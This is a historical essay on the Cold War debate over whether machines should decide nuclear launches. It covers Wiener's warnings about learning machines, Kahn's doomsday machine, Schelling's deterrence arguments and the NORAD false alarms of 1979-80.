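# Learning machines and the nuclear button: the Cold War debate over automating pushbutton war

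## What was pushbutton war, and who argued about machines that might wage it?

Writers in the 1950s and 1960s used "pushbutton war" to mean a war fought with long-range missiles that a commander could launch remotely within minutes. The button was a figure of speech, since a real launch order had to pass from the president through military headquarters to the missile crews, with people at every stage. Still, starting a nuclear war now came down to sending a signal. A machine could do that, so it was natural to ask whether a machine might also choose when to send it.

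Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines might well come to control the nuclear button. He asked what such a machine could learn from, since nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

### How missiles shortened the warning

The United States designed its first large warning system against bombers, which are slow compared with missiles. In February 1954 President Eisenhower approved the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations along the Arctic edge of North America. Its planners wanted at least two hours' notice of an attack by supersonic bombers, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history that the Institute for Defense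 Analyses prepared for the Department of Defense. In two hours, officers could check a radar sighting, reach the president and get their own aircraft off the ground.

Builders finished the main line in early 1957. In October of that year the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit, and American planners understood that they would soon face the intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that carries a warhead from one continent to another. The Arctic radars kept the lesser job of watching for bombers that might follow a first strike by missiles. The Air Force built new radars to detect the missiles, called the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, and the first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating at the end of September 1960. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) reports from declassified papers that this system could give the government about fifteen minutes' notice.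 That was an eighth of the warning time the planners of the Arctic line had wanted.

Officials disagreed about whether fifteen minutes was enough time to respond to a warning. In July 1960 the staff who prepared papers for the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, asked whether the country should revise its doctrine on responding to a warning, given how little time there was to react. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, was more confident. In November 1961 he told a senator that fifteen minutes was long enough for officers to assess the warning, the president to confer with his advisers, the order to go out, and the bombers on alert and some of the missiles to leave. Burr doubts that the missiles of 1961 could have met that timetable, because the Atlas, the main American type, was cumbersome and could launch quickly only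 if it was already fuelled and on alert.

The Minuteman missile removed much of that difficulty because it burned solid fuel, so crews did not have to fill its tanks before firing. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that, once the first twenty missiles were on normal alert, all twenty could be launched in thirty seconds. If that figure was right, launching took very little of the fifteen minutes. People needed nearly all the rest to read the warning, find one another, talk and decide.

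Missiles also could not be recalled after launch. Under a procedure called Positive Control, which Eisenhower approved in 1958, bombers could take off on an alarm, fly to a holding point near Soviet territory and wait there for an order to attack or go home. If the alarm turned out to be false, little more than fuel would be wasted. A president could therefore launch bombers before deciding whether to go to war, but had to make that decision before launching missiles.

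### Detecting, advising, deciding and carrying out

People who talk of machines "running" a nuclear war often merge four jobs: detecting an attack, advising a leader, deciding to launch, and carrying out the order. Wainstein and colleagues describe how these jobs fitted together in the mid-1950s. When radars in the Arctic picked up an aircraft, a centre in Colorado Springs interpreted the sighting and alerted the Air Force command post in the Pentagon. The command post passed the warning to the president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, sent its aircraft to their launching points, where they waited for an order that only the president could release.

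A government can automate these jobs separately, with quite different consequences. An automatic radar alarm can be wrong, but a person can look at the screen and overrule it. A computer that advises may work out how many missiles are coming, or what would happen after each possible reply, and leave the choice to people. If a computer decides, its output is the launch order. Machines can carry out an order almost entirely automatically without deciding whether to give it. Evidence of automatic radars or of missiles that fire in seconds therefore doesn't show that the decision to launch was automated, though it is easy to confuse the two.

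Wiener cared about the line between advice and decision. In *Machines Smarter Than Men*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said he had heard people call for machine systems that would tell a government when to push the button. He wanted systems that would tell it what would happen if it pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. He did not object to using computers in military planning as such. Asked whether they were necessary for military decisions, he said yes, and added that people could use them very unwisely.

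The distinction was harder to maintain in practice than in theory. A president with a few minutes and one source of information has little basis for questioning what that source reports. Wainstein and colleagues saw this difficulty in the new missile-warning systems. They thought the country had come to depend almost entirely on advanced technology and split-second procedures, while the people in charge were not fully ready to accept what a warning from these systems would imply.

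### Some terms

An automaton is a machine that acts on incoming signals by fixed rules, without a person deciding each step. A thermostat is an automaton, and so is a hypothetical device that fires missiles whenever three separate radars report an attack. People could read that device's rule beforehand to learn what it would do, and argue about whether three radars were enough.

A learning machine changes how it makes choices in light of past results. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some principle, and adjusts that principle to do better by a "criterion of merit", or score. In checkers, the score is whether the machine won, which anyone who knows the rules can determine. The designers of a learning machine choose the score and the method of adjustment, but the finished machine's rule for picking moves comes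 from its experience, and they may not have foreseen it. The machine's experience and what the score measures therefore matter far more than they do for a thermostat.

A war game is a simulated conflict played by people, computers or both, under rules that determine what each action does. Officers trained with war games on maps for generations before computers existed. For a machine to learn from such a game, the rules must also define what counts as winning.

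Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It differs from launch under attack, in which a government fires after the first warheads have exploded, and from pre-emption, in which it fires first because it believes the enemy is about to. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, was already distinguishing some of these cases in a 1958 memorandum. He thought the American president and the British prime minister might have time to consult if there was only a warning, but not if bombs were already falling.

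Launch on warning belongs in any account of automation because it makes the order to launch depend on what the sensors report, before any explosion has confirmed it. A president can still give that order, so the policy does not require a machine to decide anything. When Wiener lectured on the subject in 1959, officials were discussing launch on warning and disagreeing about it. According to Burr, a special option for it entered the American nuclear war plan only in 1979. The National Security Archive (2019), a private research group that publishes declassified records, also says it became a feature of American strategy in the late 1970s. Critics have attacked it ever since for the risk of an accidental launch.

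Predelegation is authority a head of government gives commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if nobody can reach him. Automation was attractive partly because the president might be dead or cut off when a decision was needed. Predelegation addresses that worry by moving the decision to another person rather than to a machine.

### The people in the argument

Wiener had worked on the theory of automatic control for years before he took up the subject. According to U.S. News & World Report, he was born in 1894, entered Tufts University at eleven, earned a doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and taught at MIT from 1919. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) gave its name to a new field, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. He criticized computing from within the field and did not want to stop people from building computers.

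Wiener had been uneasy about literal-minded machines for some time. In 1949, the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, but the editor turned down two drafts. In the second, which survives, Wiener warned that machines would do what people asked even when they should have asked for something else, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. He then wrote a book for general readers on the social side of his subject, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954.

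The passage on pushbutton war comes from a lecture Norbert Wiener gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion that grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar near Paris that summer. He signed the preface in August 1963, and the book appeared in 1964. The interview with *U.S. News & World Report* appeared on 24 February 1964.

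Wiener probably knew very little about actual military plans, and his careful wording reflects this. In the *Science* article he called it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button, and he thought that automata which did not learn were "probably already in use" in the field. In *God and Golem* he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States, or both, were toying with the idea. By the time of the interview he had "no doubt" that people were considering it, but his reason was that such ideas were current and he would be surprised if nobody had taken them up. He did not name a project, an office or a document in any of these passages. They are good evidence of what an informed scientist feared in those years, but they don't show that anyone had built or ordered a learning machine to launch missiles.

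Officials were arguing about warning and reaction time in secret papers. Jerome Wiesner, another MIT professor, told Eisenhower in June 1959 that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles as they rose could give the United States time to fire its own before it lost them. A year later Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, questioned whether anyone needed such an instant reaction. Both men were discussing how fast a government should act on a warning, not a machine that learned when to act. Wiener, who wrote for the public, gave no sign of having seen such papers.

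Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example of a learning machine, but he rejected Wiener's conclusions from it. "A machine is not a genie," he replied, as quoted by Freethink. He argued that a machine had no will of its own and that nothing came out of it that people had not put in. Wiener had opened his lecture by attacking that belief. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist, wrote at length about how countries might fight and survive a nuclear war. He also imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a set line. He did much of this work at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that grew out of an Air Force project after the Second World War and studied nuclear strategy, partly through war games.

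### Wiener's argument in brief

Wiener made the argument in only two paragraphs of his 1960 article. Nobody could train a launch machine on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change before the experience was complete. The machine would have to learn from war games, as officers already did, and it would learn to satisfy the game's rule for victory. If that rule did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

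## Why would anyone hand the launch decision to a machine?

Wiener suspected that some people wanted machines to push the button, but he did not set out their reasons. The clearest account of those reasons comes from two strategists who were not asking for such a machine, Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND. Both wrote about deterrence, which means discouraging an enemy from attacking by making the harm it can expect greater than any gain. A threat to hit back deters only if the enemy expects it to be carried out, and people may fail to do so. They may take too long to decide, be killed in the attack, or see no point in destroying the enemy's cities after losing their own. Each of these weaknesses was a separate argument for a machine.

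### Speed

If an enemy can destroy missiles and bombers on the ground, a country that waits for proof of an attack may have nothing left to retaliate with. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) listed the equipment meant to give the United States the minutes it needed: radar, satellites with infrared sensors to spot missiles while their engines burned, and a "bomb-alarm" system to report nuclear explosions on American soil the instant they occurred. This electronic equipment was fast, but the leader who received the report might be "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer."

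A computer could compare the reports and send the order in seconds, leaving nearly all of the fifteen minutes to launch the weapons. In its strongest form, the argument from speed is that an enemy who knew this would see nothing to gain from surprise and would probably not attack at all.

Schelling's "too wise" points to the problem with this. The owner of a force that can leave within fifteen minutes faces an awful choice at every alarm. Launching at once may start a war over a false alarm, and waiting may mean losing the force to a real attack. A computer decides faster, but it works from the same sensor reports as the president and has no better evidence that the attack is real.

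Schelling gave no formula for this, but simple arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *A* the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and *B* the harm from launching if it is false. Launching does less harm on average than waiting when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*). If the two harms are equal, launching does less harm whenever the alarm is more likely to be real than false. If a war by mistake is 99 times as bad as the harm from waiting, the probability that the alarm is real must be above 99 per cent. Any machine that fires by a fixed rule has such a threshold built in, even if its designers never calculated it.

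Faster computing changes none of these quantities, but putting the weapons where the enemy cannot destroy them makes *A* smaller. Schelling's examples were underground missile sites, mobile missiles, submarines, and bombers that stay in the air. Money could be spent on these or on better warning, and he thought weapons that could survive without warning gave "double security". Their owner could take a few minutes to check an ambiguous report. The Soviet Union, knowing this, would have less reason to fear a hasty American launch and so less reason to launch hastily itself.

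That second effect counts heavily against automating for speed. Schelling thought accidental war was likely only if each side saw an enormous advantage in striking first and knew that the other side saw it too. A country that wires its missiles to its sensors gives its opponent a new reason to worry about every meteor and faulty radar, on either side. Schelling distinguished a force prone to accidents from a force prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air at all times might well lead to more crashes, but because part of the force would be safe, nobody would need to act on the first bad report.

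Kahn took much the same view in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), according to the extracts collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). He warned against relying only on quick reaction, because the Soviet Union was most likely to strike if it believed an American strike was coming. He also reported that most people would rather have a force that was vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accidents than an invulnerable force with a one per cent risk of accidental war.

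Forces that could survive an attack, and so wait before launching, were easier to recommend than to build. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depended on the ability to strike second, not on the number of weapons, since one outmoded atomic bomb might destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground. A related study, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, cautioned that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not by themselves guarantee enough destruction in reply. The argument for launching quickly therefore had some force around 1960, while many American weapons were still exposed. Within a few years officials were claiming that the problem was under control. An article in the Proceedings of the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) cited McNamara's statement that the United States could absorb a Soviet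 surprise attack and still retaliate. If he was right, the country no longer had to launch before the first warhead landed, and so did not need a machine that could.

### Orders after the leaders are dead

Missiles that survive an attack still need someone to order their launch. If the first warheads kill the president and wreck the headquarters, submarine crews may never receive that order. An enemy who expected this could aim at a few leaders and ignore the missiles.

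Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, explained why a machine might do better. An ordinary force needed many complicated parts to work together almost perfectly, with split-second timing, in the strange conditions after a nuclear attack. His imaginary doomsday machine, by contrast, would be buried thousands of feet down and set off by an electromagnetic signal. That signal would travel faster than a bomb's shock wave, so even a direct hit would probably come too late to stop the machine.

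This is a good argument for automating the delivery of an order, but a weaker one for automating the decision. A government worried about losing communications can build more communication links. Schelling pointed out that controlling and communicating with the weapons was an expensive part of any nuclear force, and that small budgets could mean poor protection against confusion and mischief. A government worried about a dead president can name successors or turn to predelegation, which carries its own dangers. Forces that can wait also help, because they give a successor time to take charge and find out what has happened.

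A machine built to replace dead leaders would also have to detect that they were dead. Losing contact with headquarters would not prove it, because a cut cable could have the same effect as an attack. Its designers could make it wait for nuclear explosions too, but detecting one would not establish who caused it or why. Schelling mentioned both predictions that petty dictators might soon be able to set off a nuclear bomb and newspaper reports of American weapons falling out of aircraft in peacetime. A surviving officer might be badly informed about such an event, but he could try to find out more before acting.

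The argument still has force in one extreme case, where an attack kills or cuts off everyone with authority to retaliate. It is much less clear what retaliating would achieve by then.

### A threat that nobody can take back

Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* that if a president's anger cooled long enough for him to think, he would realise that retaliation could not undo the damage. Making the best of a bad situation might then make more sense to him than revenge. An enemy can follow the same reasoning before attacking, so although the threat to retaliate is worth making in advance, the enemy may not believe it.

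Schelling had already worked on this problem outside the context of nuclear war, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He described a buyer who would pay up to twenty for something and a seller who knows it. The buyer announces that he is resolved not to go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is hard to tell whether the buyer fooled him or convinced him, and the buyer himself may not know what he would have done if the seller had held out. Resolve alone is a weak commitment because the person can change his mind.

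A better method is to attach a penalty to giving way, or to make it impossible. Teaching slides from the University of Helsinki (2005) illustrate this with the sale of a car. The buyer would pay up to 10,000 and the seller would accept as little as 6,000, so any price between the two would suit both. The seller then makes an agreement with a third party that penalises him if he sells for less than 10,000. If the penalty is 5,000, a sale at 9,000 would leave him with 4,000, which is less than the car is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. A buyer who knows about the agreement can pay 10,000 or go without. The seller has gained bargaining power by removing some of his own choices.

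The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which made this way of thinking familiar to students of war. In the essay, commitment works because opponents also share interests. The buyer and the seller would both rather make a sale than lose it, and two nuclear powers would both rather avoid a war. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who had always thought conflict and common interest were separable, and who learned from the book that they could be parts of a single structure.

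A machine that retaliates automatically would be an extreme form of the seller's contract. To deter an attack, the government would give up its chance to relent after one. For this to work, the enemy has to know about the machine beforehand and believe that nobody can switch it off. The enemy must also be free to back down. Suppose the car buyer has signed a contract of his own that punishes him for paying more than 7,000. Then there is no sale, although both people wanted one. Two governments that bind themselves to incompatible demands would be in the same position, with far more to lose.

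Governments can also make threats believable without a machine. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night calculating whether that was the right policy. People expect a country to defend its homeland. Declaring war over Poland was a different kind of decision, and threats made on behalf of other countries are harder to believe. American troops were stationed in Europe partly to make such threats more believable. Lecture notes from UC San Diego describe them as a trip-wire, because a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of Americans, and the United States could hardly have stayed out after that. This made the response nearly automatic, but a president would still have chosen its form and timing.

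A threat does not have to be certain to deter, either. Kahn thought that the mere power to destroy must give an enemy some qualms, since the enemy could not rule out its use by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. He also suggested that a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. If so, a machine that would certainly retaliate is little better as a deterrent than a president who probably would.

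### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn tested the case for certainty by imagining a device that would make retaliation completely certain. He supposed that for about ten billion dollars a country might build a machine able to destroy the earth, bury it out of the enemy's reach and connect it to a computer with thousands of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the machine, so a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would be ordering his own death. In the terms set out earlier, this device is an automaton with a very simple rule.

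Kahn then listed six qualities a deterrent should have: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. By "inexorable" he meant that neither an attack nor a failure of nerve could prevent the response, and he noted that automatic operation kept humanitarian feeling or enemy threats from weakening resolve. By "persuasive" he meant that even a simple-minded opponent could understand it. He judged the doomsday machine likely to beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five qualities, surprisingly including accidents. He thought the machine would have so few buttons and such a simple design that engineers could see where trouble might arise and guard against it better than they could with scattered submarines, missiles and bombers. The remaining chance of an accident would still be too high to accept.

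Kahn objected that the machine could not be controlled. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people "and kill them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving the trigger back to human leaders would not have satisfied him, because he did not believe that the United States or its NATO allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world.

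Kahn thought an ordinary all-out war might kill one or two hundred million people through its immediate effects, while the machine would kill all three billion then alive. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the machine would have to make a breakdown of deterrence fifteen to thirty times less likely. Kahn did not rest his case on averages, and he doubted that the public would accept such a trade-off even if deterrence did become more reliable. He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy the machine.

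He also imagined a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its owners would keep the computer well informed about world affairs and publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do. Any violation would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine, which is the same situation as the two car contracts. Even if one country published first and the other gave in, the code would have to define every provocation clearly, which Kahn thought impossible. The first disagreement over what it meant would blow up the world.

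Kahn meant the machine partly as a caricature. If it scored so well on the usual tests and was still unacceptable, he wrote, then either some of the weapons under discussion were unacceptable too, or people were talking about them in the wrong way, "very likely both". His particular target was what he called the Suicide Pact Machine or, in the book, the Homicide Pact Machine. This was an arrangement in which each side can destroy the other, neither defends its population, and any failure of deterrence automatically leads to mutual slaughter. He thought the United States had come extremely close to adopting it as official policy. In an excerpt that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he says its main advantage is that practical men would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own.

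Kahn's account of how his audiences reacted is some of the best evidence on whether anyone wanted such a machine. He had once hesitated to discuss it, for fear that an overenthusiastic colonel would issue a formal requirement for one. But almost all the senior officers and civilians he briefed over two years rejected it. It did attract intellectuals, particularly some scientists and engineers, who in his view focused on making deterrence as effective as possible and neglected everything else. He found this disquieting. Kahn is the only source for these reactions, and his audiences were judging a device that would end the world, so we can't be sure what they would have thought of a computer that launched ordinary missiles. Still, the enthusiasm he described among technical people fits Wiener's suspicion that such ideas were circulating.

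Kahn worried more about countries that had less to lose than the two great powers did, especially if the machine became cheaper. *Time* soon reported a physicist's estimate that both powers could already build bombs approaching doomsday scale and that smaller nations might be able to afford them.

The public met these questions mostly in fiction. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, a rogue general commits his country to war. In *Fail-Safe*, discussed in Brians's *Nuclear Holocausts*, a series of mishaps sends American bombers to attack Russia. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets have installed a doomsday machine, but it deters nobody because they have not yet announced it. According to the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn was one of the film's inspirations.

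### From fixed rules to machines that judge

The arguments from speed, survival and credibility do not require a machine that learns. The need for credibility is even a reason to avoid one, because an enemy has to know what will trigger the machine, and learning might change the triggers. A more flexible machine is attractive because nobody can list in advance every situation a government might face, which is the problem that defeated Kahn's criminal code. To handle more than a few obvious cases, a machine would need something like judgement.

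Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had proposed work in that direction ten years earlier. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would lead to solutions to harder problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow. Most were peaceful, such as machines to route telephone calls, translate languages or orchestrate a melody. The sixth was "machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations". He believed all eight were possible in the immediate future.

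Shannon linked such different tasks for technical reasons. Computers of the day mostly did numerical calculations that had one right answer. A chess machine could not work out every continuation, because by his estimate there were about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. It would have to apply general principles, look a few moves ahead and settle for a good move that might not be the best one. A commander choosing between plans is in a similar position. But Shannon chose chess as his starting point partly because its permitted moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. A real war has neither, so the "simplified" operations in his sixth item would be very different from real ones.

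In a review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, a Dominican friar, Father Dubarle, had already imagined a machine with a broader role, the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would probably develop. He thought it might also find the most favourable decision, within limits. He pointed out that machines for aiming anti-aircraft guns already made predictions on a small scale. He also drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, which deals with choices whose results depend on what other players choose. In his account, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every human game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

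Dubarle did not expect this soon. The machine would need an enormous amount of information, and he thought the instability of human affairs was a deeper obstacle. They resemble a game whose rules are incomplete and change during play, partly because the players react to the results. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election. He thought prediction would become stable only if most players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or if they willingly left their decisions to a privileged few. Either way, he foresaw a world state far worse than Hobbes's Leviathan.

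In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) took both Shannon and Dubarle seriously. He wrote that Shannon's remark about military decisions was no "moonshine", because game theory had already made a deep impression in Washington. He thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them.

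In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener added that something of the kind was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. He meant groups of people, rather than a computer, making policy by a mechanical technique that treated the world conflict as a game and assumed that each side would play its best strategy. He saw strong signs that the Russians were studying the theory too, and perhaps improving on it. The American version mostly assumed players of unlimited ability, whereas he thought the Russians also took account of the players' psychological limits, especially how easily they tired. He said that his evidence came more from what the Russians did than from what they wrote, and he cited no Soviet document, so this is an impression of Soviet conduct and is not evidence of Soviet plans for computers.

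Wiener already distrusted both automata and learning machines to make decisions. He argued that people should not let an automaton decide their conduct unless they had found its rules acceptable, and that a learning machine would not necessarily decide as they would have. He did not think engineers were ready to design a chess machine that could learn, but he expected they soon would be.

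## How much of the launch decision was handed to machines?

Wiener wrote in 1960 that automata which did not learn were "probably already in use" in pushbutton war, but he did not say what he thought they were doing. American records describe machines that detected missiles, predicted where they would land and sent warnings to headquarters, but none that decided to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union automated more in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, although a small crew apparently still had to take the last step in a launch.

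### From the sensor to the missile

Around 1960, engineers were willing to leave a good deal to a computer once a battle had begun. Nike Zeus, a missile meant to destroy incoming warheads, was still in development in mid-1962. According to *NORAD's Quest for Nike Zeus and a Long-Range Interceptor*, its radar would test each object in an approaching cloud and calculate a likelihood ratio, the probability that the object was a warhead divided by the probability that it was not. After the missile was launched, a computer would trigger the explosion at the moment most likely to destroy the target. The system fits Wiener's description of an automaton that does not learn, but it would only have timed an explosion in a war that had already started.

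In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alarms from that June. Their report described the whole chain from sensors to command posts at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters for warning of an attack. By then the chain had been through two more decades of automation. If people were still deciding whether to launch in 1980, a machine is unlikely to have been doing it in 1960.

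Satellites first looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket and compared it with glows recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Radars then looked for the missile itself, because the designers wanted two kinds of evidence so that one could check the other. Computers turned the readings into counts of missiles and displayed them at four command posts: NORAD's in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and a reserve post in Maryland. Data from the satellites, and from the radars watching for submarine missiles off the east and west coasts, went straight to all four. Other readings went to NORAD, which analysed them and sent on the results.

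From there, people took over. Officers at the command posts discussed any suspicious reading in a "missile display conference", and NORAD's commander judged whether it showed a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers, who could take the first steps to protect the forces. Only the third stage, a "missile attack conference", would bring in the president. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

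Hart and Goldwater concluded that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning. UPI (2019), however, reported that the military's worldwide command computers had automatic authority to order preparations for war, including putting bombers in the air. Hart and Goldwater's report deserves more weight because Hart and the committee's staff visited the command posts, and in its detailed account of June 1980, a duty controller orders the bomber crews to their aircraft.

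But that controller had little freedom. Until June 1980 his instructions were to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, so he was applying a fixed rule, much as an automaton would. The rule was tolerable because the crews only started their engines in response, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps to send the bombers to attack.

### Early false alarms

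In October 1960, within weeks of the Thule station's opening, its new missile-warning radar picked up echoes from the moon, which the system reported as a missile attack. People quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Satellites introduced around 1970 could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles launched from Soviet territory, more than earlier sensors gave. But a warning system of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles from submarines off the American coast. In 1972 NORAD began to link its warning systems into a network, and after that an error in one computer could appear on screens at several headquarters at once.

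At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, into a threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have called a higher conference, which would have included Brzezinski and the secretary of defense. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Meanwhile, Odom had been wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater later identified the object as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

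That autumn Odom also argued against a new option in the war plan for launching Minuteman missiles quickly on electronic warning. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He added that the Minuteman missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

Even a correct detection could be hard to interpret. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. The computers calculated a range of possible landing points for one of them that appeared to include the United States, and officers convened another threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, warned that such errors could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." Kahn's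 criminal code for the doomsday machine could not cover all exceptions either.

### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet missile attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning display and gone out automatically to the other command posts.

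Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the false alarm to Carter in a memorandum that Odom passed to Brzezinski with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. In less than a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed none of the launches on NORAD's display, and that the radars were also working but had detected no submarine missiles. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real.

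NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without the president or the secretary of defense. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), officials told diplomats to tell the NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The National Security Archive, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, says there had been no earlier alert.

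Accounts also differ on whether American nuclear forces were put on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) says both forces were on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, reports only that the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning, which could be true without any change in their alert status. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote his classified report within days of the event, and his account is probably the most reliable on this point.

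The best-known story about the alarm may describe a different one. In the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from telephoning the president when a third call tells him that the other warning systems show nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls on 9 November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while the November one, by Forden's account, began shortly before 9 a.m. But Gates also mentioned exercise tapes, which fit November, so he may have combined the two events.

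Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the data passed into the live display for reasons nobody could fully explain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and many later accounts repeat this, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. After four months of investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure in tests and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980).

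NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the government spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, GAO reported. Meanwhile, Brown had told Carter that a recurrence was now impossible because a new rule barred connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned.

Test data passed as real twice more within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), on 5 March a radar site that had not yet entered service was running a simulation when its computer classified a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia, following a wrong instruction, set a switch that sent out test data as real. A general was monitoring each test, the officers on duty recognised the errors quickly, and no forces reacted. The second test was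 easier to handle because the planners had notified everyone involved 72 hours beforehand.

The November data were convincing because they were designed to resemble a Soviet attack. Forden contrasts them with the faulty numbers of the following June, which formed no recognisable pattern. A more realistic simulation tests a warning system better, but it is also harder to tell from a real attack if it is mistaken for live data. Officers discovered that this attack was simulated by checking the sensors, which were separate from the simulation. A machine that received only NORAD's processed output could not have made that check.

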